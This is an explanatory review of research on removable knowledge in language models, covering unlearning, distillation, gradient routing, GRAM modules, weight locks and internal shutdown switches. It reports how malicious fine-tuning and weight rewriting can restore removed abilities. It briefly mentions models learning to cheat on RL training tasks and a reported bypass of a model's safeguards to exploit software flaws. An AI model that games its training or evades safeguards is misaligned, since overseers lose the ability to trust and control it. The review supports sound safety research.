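Lee and colleagues found that distilling an unlearned model into a student with random starting weights makes the removed ability harder to relearn. They first distilled an oracle, a model trained without Korean, and the student relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. In practice there is no oracle, so they also applied three standard unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each result into a fresh student. All the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained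 on filtered data.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation, with the undamaged suppressed model as the teacher:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A larger α made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computation. The gain in durability was noticeable at α = 0.2 for Korean but only at about 0.55 for multiplication and division. At its strongest, UNDO made the removal as durable as retraining from scratch on filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. Filtering would also have required labeling all the training data, whereas UNDO needed labels for 0.01% of it.

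Given this relation between damage and durability, the small size that makes a bottleneck attractive as a switch probably also makes its deletion less durable. Zeroing 0.1% of a model's neurons leaves nearly all the other weights unchanged, so further training can build on whatever they encode about the ability. None of these studies tested this directly by deleting a bottleneck and then distilling the resulting model.

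Distillation also has known failures. On the WMDP questions, Lee and colleagues used an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A full repair might fix this, but for a large model it would take as much computation as a substantial part of another training run.

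The quality of the student also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher made with RMU still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method. Its student was correspondingly less robust. *DUET* (2026) describes a worse case, in which aggressive unlearning made the teacher's general abilities collapse. The student's general abilities collapsed too, and it still didn't properly forget the target material.

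A teacher's outputs may pass some knowledge to a student during distillation. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students can pick up a teacher's knowledge of subjects absent from their own training data, although they often lose it later. The teachers in that study had not unlearned anything, so more knowledge was available to transfer. A teacher that suppresses a subject only on familiar kinds of question might still leak some knowledge of it. This is a reason to test the student by fine-tuning it before trusting the removal.

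## Training a model with a removable part

Ordinary training spreads an ability over many weights, and any part of the ability that survives a deletion can help it return. Developers can create a bottleneck instead of searching for one. Before training, they choose which part of the network will hold a subject, and they then confine most of what the model learns about the subject to that part so that they can delete it later. Researchers judge such a *removable module* against *data filtering*, which leaves text on the subject out of the training data. Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects that a developer wants to offer, and any text that the labelling misses stays in the training data.

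### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. After the model predicts a text, training works backwards from the error to find the gradient for each component. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed this backward step. If a component *v* feeds several later components *u*, their method computes

gradient at *v* = sum over all *u* of α × (gradient at *u*) × (effect of *v* on *u*)

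Ordinary training sets every α to 1. In *gradient routing*, the developer chooses α separately for each kind of text. An α of 0 prevents the text from changing any weights through that connection. The prediction stays the same and still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues first used this to remove a topic from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The topic was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. They proceeded in three steps:

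1. They added new neurons to some of the layers.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or even reversed learning in the original part of those layers, so that the new neurons did most of the learning.
3. They deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labelled, data filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, once the general damage it caused was taken into account.

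Deletion also caused general damage in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's *loss* (the logarithm of perplexity) by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of biology with two hazardous texts. At the end, perplexity was about 20% above its original level on the biology texts and 3% above it on web text, so some of the removal survived, but the effect was much smaller than right after the deletion.

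### Text that the labels miss

A developer who can label text for routing could also filter it out of the training data. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete, because the module can also learn from unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. For instance, training on labelled virology papers creates virology neurons in the module. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled virology papers and already reduce the error on them, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

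One test of absorption confined learning for the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely tied to that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although learning for those tokens had not been confined to it. Whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels, routing also removed more of the forest topic from the story model than filtering did.

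Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *Selective Gradient Masking*. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject to be removed, and treats three groups of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | Active | Reserved weights only |
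| Confidently labelled as something else | Set to zero | General weights only |
| Everything else | Active | All weights |

The method blocks the changes to the general weights but still lets gradients pass back through them to earlier layers. Gradient routing can also block those gradients, which disrupts training. Setting the reserved part to zero on some general text also trains the later layers to work without it before it is deleted.

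To test the method with missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, 20% of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The *leakage* into the general weights was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100%, since the model would learn normally from all the text that the filter missed. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are tiny models.

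#### Biology in Wikipedia

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so some biology remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared the result with a weak filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

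They converted each model's loss into the amount of training an unfiltered model would need to match it. On biology, the masked model fell 99% short of the full amount, compared with 95% and 96% for the filtered models. On the neighbouring subjects, it fell 38% short, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine and chemistry. On general knowledge, the masked model fell 5% short, while the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because general articles made up more of their training.

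The removal was also much more durable than conventional unlearning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for the model treated with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 for both the strictly filtered model and the masked model.

A model that is weaker overall could also take longer to relearn biology, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In the later stages, the masked model relearned at the same rate as the weakly filtered one. Its resistance was therefore close to that of a model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology, which is about the most any removal can achieve.

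The masked model had a different weakness. It knew little biology even before the reserved part was deleted, falling 85% short on the subject. A looser version, which let some shared weights learn from biology articles, fell only 30% short before the deletion and 88% after it. This weakness doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to discard a subject, but one who wants to switch it on and off needs a model that is capable when the subject is on.

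### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method that should work well in both states. They call it *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. Each MLP layer contains a large *core* MLP, which is always active, and one small extra MLP for each restricted subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

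Here *h* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router, so the model cannot select modules. Deleting a module has the same effect as setting its *m* to 0 in every layer.

A module is a small share of the network but much larger than a single sparse feature or a set of keystone neurons. In the model with 800 million parameters, the core has 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers, and each module adds 640 per layer. Each module therefore has 15,360 neurons and 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the original model. The bottleneck that GRAM creates spans every layer of the network.

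The training rules depend on the text:

- On text about a restricted subject, the core and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The general weights, which include the attention heads as well as the core, learn from it only some of the time, and stay frozen otherwise.
- On general text, the general weights always learn. Some of the time, training also switches on one module at random, which then learns from the text too.

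In the 800-million-parameter model, the general weights learned from 50% of the batches on restricted subjects, and a random module was active on 20% of the general batches. In a smaller model trained on stories, these shares were 30% and 50%.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a *compute ratio*, which compares each model with a *baseline*, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

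compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss / training steps in the baseline's whole run

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.9 after 5,000 steps and 2.7 at the end. Another model with a loss of 2.9 has a compute ratio of 0.5, because the baseline reached that loss halfway through its training. A model with a loss below 2.7 has a ratio above 1.

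To find the number of steps for any loss, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss *L* after *s* steps and then solve it for *s*:

*L* = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α), so *s* = (*A* / *L*)^(1/α) − *s*₀

The constants *A*, *s*₀ and α are different for each subject. This α is unrelated to the α in gradient routing. The researchers put the baseline's own final loss through the same curve, so errors in the fit largely cancel out.

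Loss falls quickly at first, and the second half of training lowers it only a little, so a compute ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half the knowledge is gone. In the example, the losses of 2.9 and 2.7 differ by about 7%. A ratio of 0 is an unrealistic target because a model that has never seen a virology paper still learns grammar and some biology from other text. The ratio of a model trained on filtered data is a fairer target.

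The ratio also shows why the general weights are not frozen on every restricted text. In the story model, Roland and colleagues varied how often these weights learned from such text. When the weights always learned from it rather than never, the model was better at general stories, where the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and at topics whose module was on, where it rose from 0.88 to 1.04. But the model was also better at the removed topics, which it was supposed to lose, and the ratio there rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

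Switching on random modules during training involves a similar compromise. When this was never done, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. When a random module was always on in training, the core came to depend on one, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79. Intermediate settings gave a ratio of about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

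### Removing story topics

The story model has 26 million parameters and was trained on two million artificial children's stories labelled by topic, with 48 topics in all. Roland and colleagues gave modules to four restricted topics: deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on only the 44 general topics and four on the general topics plus one restricted topic each.

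The single GRAM model closely matched all five. Its average ratio was 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, GRAM reached 0.86 and filtering reached 0.87.

Removing the module also changed what the model wrote. One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still coherent, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

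How much the model lost depended on the topic. With all four modules off, the ratio was 0.61 for deadlines but 0.90 for bygone eras, and the filtered model had nearly the same values. Training on the other 44 topics evidently gives a model most of what it needs to predict a story set in the past, so neither method can remove that ability without also removing some of the general stories.

### Four dual-use subjects

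Knowledge is *dual-use* if it can be used for both good and harm, as virology can be used to develop vaccines or weapons. For a realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, program code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

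Besides data filtering, they compared GRAM with two other methods. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, starts with a model trained only on the general text. The developer freezes its weights and then trains a separate *adapter* for each subject. An adapter replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. A matrix of 1,600 by 6,400 has about 10.2 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have about one million if their shared dimension is 128, the value used here. Deleting an adapter leaves the frozen weights exactly as they were before the model studied the subject.

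*MaxEnt*, a conventional unlearning method, trains the finished baseline model to spread probability as evenly as possible over the vocabulary when given text on a removed subject.

The table shows the compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with all four subjects removed and four that each keep one subject. For malicious fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from the removed subject and kept the best result from up to 200 passes through them.

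| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most at first, but the fine-tuning reversed nearly all of it, as happened with most unlearning methods in other studies. The other three methods kept most of their effect. GRAM achieved about 97% of filtering's reduction on the removed subjects (0.457 versus 0.470), using one training run instead of five.

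Here LoRA removed slightly more than GRAM and resisted fine-tuning slightly better, while the small differences on general and retained text were within the margin of error. The form of the module doesn't seem to matter much. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and LoRA's adapters as small MLPs, and each training procedure gave about the same results with either form.

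Both methods did better on the retained subjects than filtering did. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from learning all four subjects together, since each may help with the others. GRAM's training also used the restricted text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data would imply, which probably contributed to the better results.

#### Knowledge that does not separate

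The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, according to the project page of Roland and colleagues. The model had lost nearly all its ability in Lisp but still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did after three quarters of its training.

This seems to have happened mainly because the general text included program code and other scientific papers, which teach much of what the cybersecurity papers require. LoRA scored 0.72 on cybersecurity in the same configuration even though its active weights had never trained on the cybersecurity papers, so routing was not the main problem. A developer could remove more of the ability only by also restricting some of that general text.

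The problem could be worse for more closely related subjects. Someone who knows enough biology to be useful in a hospital already knows a good deal about viruses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. With a removable module, developers don't have to find where ordinary training has put the knowledge, but they still can't cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge when the two overlap.

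### Combined modules and missing labels

GRAM clearly outperformed LoRA in two other tests. In the first, Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, although GRAM had never trained with more than one active.

| Compute ratio | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all modules | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

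LoRA lost a lot, while GRAM lost only a little. This matters because four modules allow 16 combinations, and a developer would otherwise have to train a separate filtered model for each one. With all the modules on, however, GRAM's ratio for Lisp was only 0.84, the same as LoRA's. The researchers do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

The other test used a 400-million-parameter model and removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let the whole network learn from it, so that absorption could direct the knowledge to the right module.

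| Compute ratio on removed subjects | After removal | After malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed far more than filtering, which is normally the standard to match, but fine-tuning then reduced its lead from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the knowledge had probably stayed in the general weights, where a little training could revive it. A real classifier is likely to miss unusual or disguised texts more often than typical ones, and Roland and colleagues list such uneven labelling errors as a question for further work.

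### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To see how size affects the results, the researchers trained models of seven sizes and increased the amount of data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The table shows results for the smallest model, the largest and the one described above.

| Model size | Removed: filtering | Removed: GRAM | Removed: LoRA | Fine-tuned: filtering | Fine-tuned: GRAM | Fine-tuned: LoRA |
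|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every model size, and the gap from the baseline on the removed subjects widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model spends most of its training on basic language, which it can learn from any text. A larger baseline also learns more that is specific to each subject, which a model cannot learn without the relevant text.

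The improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the attack used half a million tokens whatever the model's size. That is about 22% of the text that the smallest baseline saw on each restricted subject, but 0.2% of what the largest saw. An attacker facing a larger model might well collect more data. The researchers describe their attack as limited and expect that more data or computation would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

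Larger models also remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, which also improves with size. A large model with a ratio of 0.42 can therefore predict cybersecurity papers better than a small model with a ratio of 0.70. For judging what a person could do with the model's help, its absolute ability matters more than how far it lags behind its baseline.

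The results for the two largest sizes, two and five billion parameters, also rest on a single run each. The largest GRAM model had an odd score of 1.51 on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. The old procedure had weakened the modules' learning, so the researchers had compensated by showing the modules more restricted text. They did not reduce the amount of this text when they fixed the procedure.

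### A switch for each source

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, so it would be impractical for removing any one of millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a method for doing this at about the same time, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their models, called NULLs, have *backbone* neurons that are active on every text and a shared pool of *sink* neurons. Each source activates its own fixed, randomly chosen subset of the sink neurons.

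The model had one billion parameters and was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Unlike GRAM, the method lets the backbone learn from every article and relies on interference to separate facts found in one article from facts that many share. When a fact appears in only one article, changes from the others disturb it in the backbone. That article's sinks receive far fewer competing changes, so they learn the fact first and leave the backbone little error to correct. When many articles share a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone.

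To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues used the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model lost most facts that only the removed article had contained, but kept facts that appeared elsewhere or that it could infer. A model retrained without the article behaved similarly. Two conventional unlearning methods damaged shared facts at about the same rate as they removed the targeted ones.

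In a second model, the seven Harry Potter books counted as one source. With its sinks off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them, while a conventional unlearning method failed within ten fine-tuning steps. The separation did not measurably reduce accuracy on four standard tests, which averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

These tests turned the sinks off but left them in the model. Anyone with the model file could switch them on again, so removing them durably would require setting their weights to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues mention as an option. But in the Wikipedia model, about 75,000 articles share each sink. If each article's subset of sinks is random, permanently deleting 55 articles would erase about half of all the sinks, and with them much of what the model knows about the other articles. The method is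 better suited to a developer who keeps control of the model and can block a source each time the model runs.

### From predicting text to following instructions

All the GRAM results are measurements of loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Loss is usually a good guide to other abilities, but the researchers did not test whether deleting the virology module stops a model from answering expert questions or planning an experiment. Shilov and colleagues also relied on loss, because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. They also expect that someone could supply the missing information in the prompt, a weakness shared by models trained on filtered data.

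After training a model to predict text, developers normally train it to follow instructions so that it can work as an assistant. Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to do this with GRAM. The new training could strengthen or weaken the separation between the module and the general weights. For instance, if the examples include questions about viruses and every weight can change, the general weights may learn some of what the module was meant to hold. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same problem open for NULLs.

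Adding removable parts after the initial training would avoid retraining from scratch, but by then the rest of the network already contains the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge into new experts in a finished mixture-of-experts model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP benchmark after the researchers deleted those experts, because masking controls where new learning goes but doesn't remove knowledge from the old weights. Two further training techniques moved more of the knowledge, but a separate cleanup still had to remove the rest.

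The approach works better for something the model hasn't learned yet. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added neurons to finished models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the models then learned to cheat on training tasks, the method confined the cheating largely to the added neurons, and deleting those neurons removed most or all of it.

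## Use as a shutdown switch or a capability limit

A developer could remove a bottleneck to stop a whole model, or to withhold one ability while the rest keeps working. Deleting super weights or keystone neurons could shut a model down, but anyone able to delete them usually has an easier way to stop it. Withholding one ability is more useful, because ending the process stops every ability at once. How well this works depends mainly on who has the weights.

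### Shutting down a whole model

The argument against an internal shutdown switch has four steps:

1. To change a weight or an activation in a running model, an operator needs control of the software or hardware that runs it.
2. Someone with that control can usually end the process, cut the power or disconnect the network.
3. Ending the process stops every ability. A damaged model keeps running and may keep some knowledge, as OLMo-7B did when it lost its super weights but still answered most science questions.
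4. An internal switch therefore adds something only if the weights are out of the operator's hands, or if only part of the model should stop.

An operator can shut off a model without removing any part of its network. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", since unplugging a cable may be enough. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The suspension lasted until the department lifted the controls later that month.

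The bill in the Roll Call headline would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in some emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company that runs its own servers could comply using ordinary controls. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes such controls at many levels, from a single chip or network address to a whole data centre. Each has its own owner, and someone must work out where an incident comes from before choosing one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) adds that it is still unclear who would use the switch and what it would turn off. A bottleneck inside the model would not solve any of these problems.

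#### When someone else holds the weights

An operator can't edit a copy of the model on someone else's computer. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster. Even if only a few people had the weights, authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

If the operator had deleted a super weight before the copy escaped, the new holder could restore it by writing back one number, taken from a copy of the model that still has it. Without such a copy, the holder could try retraining the model, with every other weight still intact.

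An operator can make this harder by never storing the complete model in one place. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, tested this approach on image and text classifiers. They zeroed the 5% of neurons with the largest weights and treated the missing values as a key, to be kept in protected hardware. Without the key, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and writing the values back restored it in one step.

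They also tried to recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the locked model on up to 20% of the original dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, accuracy reached at most 28.3%, compared with 92.6% for the unlocked model, so completeness was still 78%. But 20% of that set is 12,000 pictures, which is normally enough to train a new classifier to much higher accuracy. The attack probably used poor settings, and a thief with that much data could train another model instead. The study did not cover models that generate text.

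Three older locking methods failed after ordinary fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on new sets of pictures still scored between 76% and 93% without the key. Fine-tuning had changed the rest of the network, which could then do the task without the missing part. The new method avoids this by allowing only the key weights to change.

The size of the key also matters because secure memory is limited. Wang, Ma and colleagues say an application typically has about 10 megabytes of it in one common kind of protected hardware. A super weight would fit easily, but 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 700 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The smallest bottlenecks are the easiest to protect this way, but withholding them leaves a thief with the most complete model to retrain.

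*LLA* (2025) ties a model to particular chips instead. It adds a shuffle just before the MLP's down-projection. A secret key in the chip controls the shuffle, and a wrong key badly degrades the output. Such designs could make a stolen model file less useful, but they have to be in place before the theft.

#### Speed and a second safeguard

Changing a few numbers in memory takes much less time than reloading a large model, so an operator could use an internal switch to disable a model during a suspected emergency and restore it moments later. That could make people readier to act, since Vermeer points out that a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. However, an operator can also quickly pause a process or block its requests, without leaving a damaged model connected to other systems.

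An internal switch could also serve as a second safeguard. If two switches each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because deleting a weight and ending a process both require access to the same machine. An intruder who had blocked one would probably have blocked the other.

A switch that needs no command would be more independent. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests chips that stop unless a message arrives every minute. A bottleneck could work similarly if protected hardware held the missing weights and erased them when the messages stopped. This is the best case for an internal shutdown switch, though nobody in these studies has built one. A chip that can erase weights could presumably also stop computing.

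### Withholding one ability

The June suspension followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find and exploit software flaws. Users lost access to the whole model. With a removable cybersecurity module, Anthropic might have been able to keep offering the rest of it. But the government's order applied to whole models, and cybersecurity was one of the subjects that GRAM separated least cleanly.

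The same removal can be hard to reverse in one setting and trivial in another:

| Situation | Who could reverse the removal | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Staff with access to the weights, or a thief | A copy of the missing part, or retraining |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Any customer who can fine-tune the model | Relevant texts, a small training job and a way past the provider's checks |
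| Released weights, part deleted | Anyone who downloads the model | Relevant texts and computing power, or an earlier copy |
| Released weights, part present but disabled | Anyone who downloads the model | A small software change, or the secret key if there is one |

#### Hosted models

Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so they can't retrain the model or put a deleted module back. Whether the removal survives fine-tuning therefore matters only if someone steals the weights. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls intended to protect model weights. The developer can also use methods that would be useless in a released model, such as suppressing sparse features at run time, and can keep the full version for vetted users.

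It still matters whether the removal is complete and selective. If the switch only blocks access to the knowledge, a cleverly written prompt may restore it. Even when the knowledge is gone, a user can supply some of it in the prompt. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the longer-term problem that a model that keeps learning while in use might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

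#### Hosted fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model with their own data on the developer's servers. This changes the weights, though customers never see them. It may also restore an ability that unlearning has only suppressed, since 16 or fewer training steps did so in several experiments.

The provider can inspect each fine-tuning job before the customer uses the result. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to score the risk. Over more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the best version detected 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. At those rates, if 20 of 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would catch about 11 and flag about 100 harmless jobs.

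These attacks were attempts to bypass safeguards in general, so the detection rate might differ for attempts to restore one deleted subject. The provider would have an advantage there, because it could test the finished model on that subject directly. It could also limit how much training a customer may do.

#### Released weights with the part deleted

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back, so a deletion has to withstand any retraining those people can afford.

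The best removable modules roughly match data filtering, so results from filtering suggest how much retraining a good deletion might withstand. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. It also notes that this is not much in absolute terms, and that a few thousand more steps would take little computation. The lack of good training texts on the dangerous subject might be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computation.

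Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question even this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. The researchers rewrote the weights of a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* without changing its outputs or training it further, then fine-tuned it on biology questions. After 293 steps, it answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original filtered model and 68.9% for an unfiltered model.

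The rewritten model scored 54.0% on questions held back from training, compared with 45.3% for the original filtered model and 60.0% for the unfiltered model, so about 40% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models remained. The comparison also favours the attack, because the unfiltered model kept its original weights, and a similar rewriting might have made it learn faster too. Filtering may still have removed something useful, but the speed of relearning in one training setup is not a reliable measure of how much.

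Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing an example, that a model can learn the right answers in a single training step even when its output contains no information about them. This is possible because the features it needs are still present earlier in the network. Deleting a bottleneck could have the same result if it removes the last step of an ability and leaves the earlier steps intact.

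AE Studio, the company that developed GRAM with Anthropic, favours releasing a very capable American open-weight model after removing its dangerous abilities. GRAM's resistance to retraining makes this more plausible than relying on refusals. But its developers tested that resistance against only a small amount of retraining, and people who download a model can do far more.

#### Released weights with the part disabled

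If the released file still contains a module that a setting turns off, anyone with the file can change the setting. Removing a refusal direction is similarly easy. To keep the ability locked, the developer has to withhold something needed to switch it on.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes *tiered language models*, which behave normally as released but gain an extra ability when some of their weights are rearranged according to a secret key. The key is small and lists which attention heads and MLP neurons to swap between layers, involving about 5% of the parameters. Swapping parts of an ordinary finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The developer then fine-tunes only the swappable weights on private data, in the secret arrangement, and penalises any change in the public model's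 behaviour.

In a model with 180 million parameters, the secret arrangement learned 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public one recalled none. The researchers then fine-tuned the public model on half the biographies, as an attacker might. After 100 passes through the data, it still recalled none of the other half, just like a model that had never seen them. With partly correct keys, accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were correct.

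The protection requires little extra training. The public model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one, and training the second arrangement added as little as 5% to the computation. The lock's security is less certain, because a simple test could partly identify which weights belonged to the locked section, and El Feghali and colleagues did not try a systematic search for the key or prove that one would fail. Near-zero accuracy also doesn't rule out smaller signs that a guess at the key is getting closer. Even if the lock couldn't be broken without the key, one authorised user could leak the key. It would then unlock every downloaded copy, and the developer couldn't revoke it.

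### A switch is also a point of failure

If removing a small part disables a model, accidental damage to that part can disable it too. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a *bit flip* changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Radiation and unstable voltage can flip bits by chance, and attackers can flip them in some memory chips.

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) simulated random bit flips in a language model with 125 million parameters. Most trials barely affected the model, but in 26 of 500 its perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst case it reached 6,442. Each trial flipped many bits, but Liu and Chen examined some of the failures and found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own.

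The mechanism resembles that of super weights:

error in the output = activation × error in the weight

The harmful flips affected weights that multiply one unusually large activation. This activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error in a weight did at least 30 times as much damage there. Liu and Chen's defence rotates the activations to spread large values over many entries, and rotates the weights to match so that the layer still computes the same result. For example, a value of 6 spread evenly over 900 entries becomes 6/√900, or 0.2, in each.

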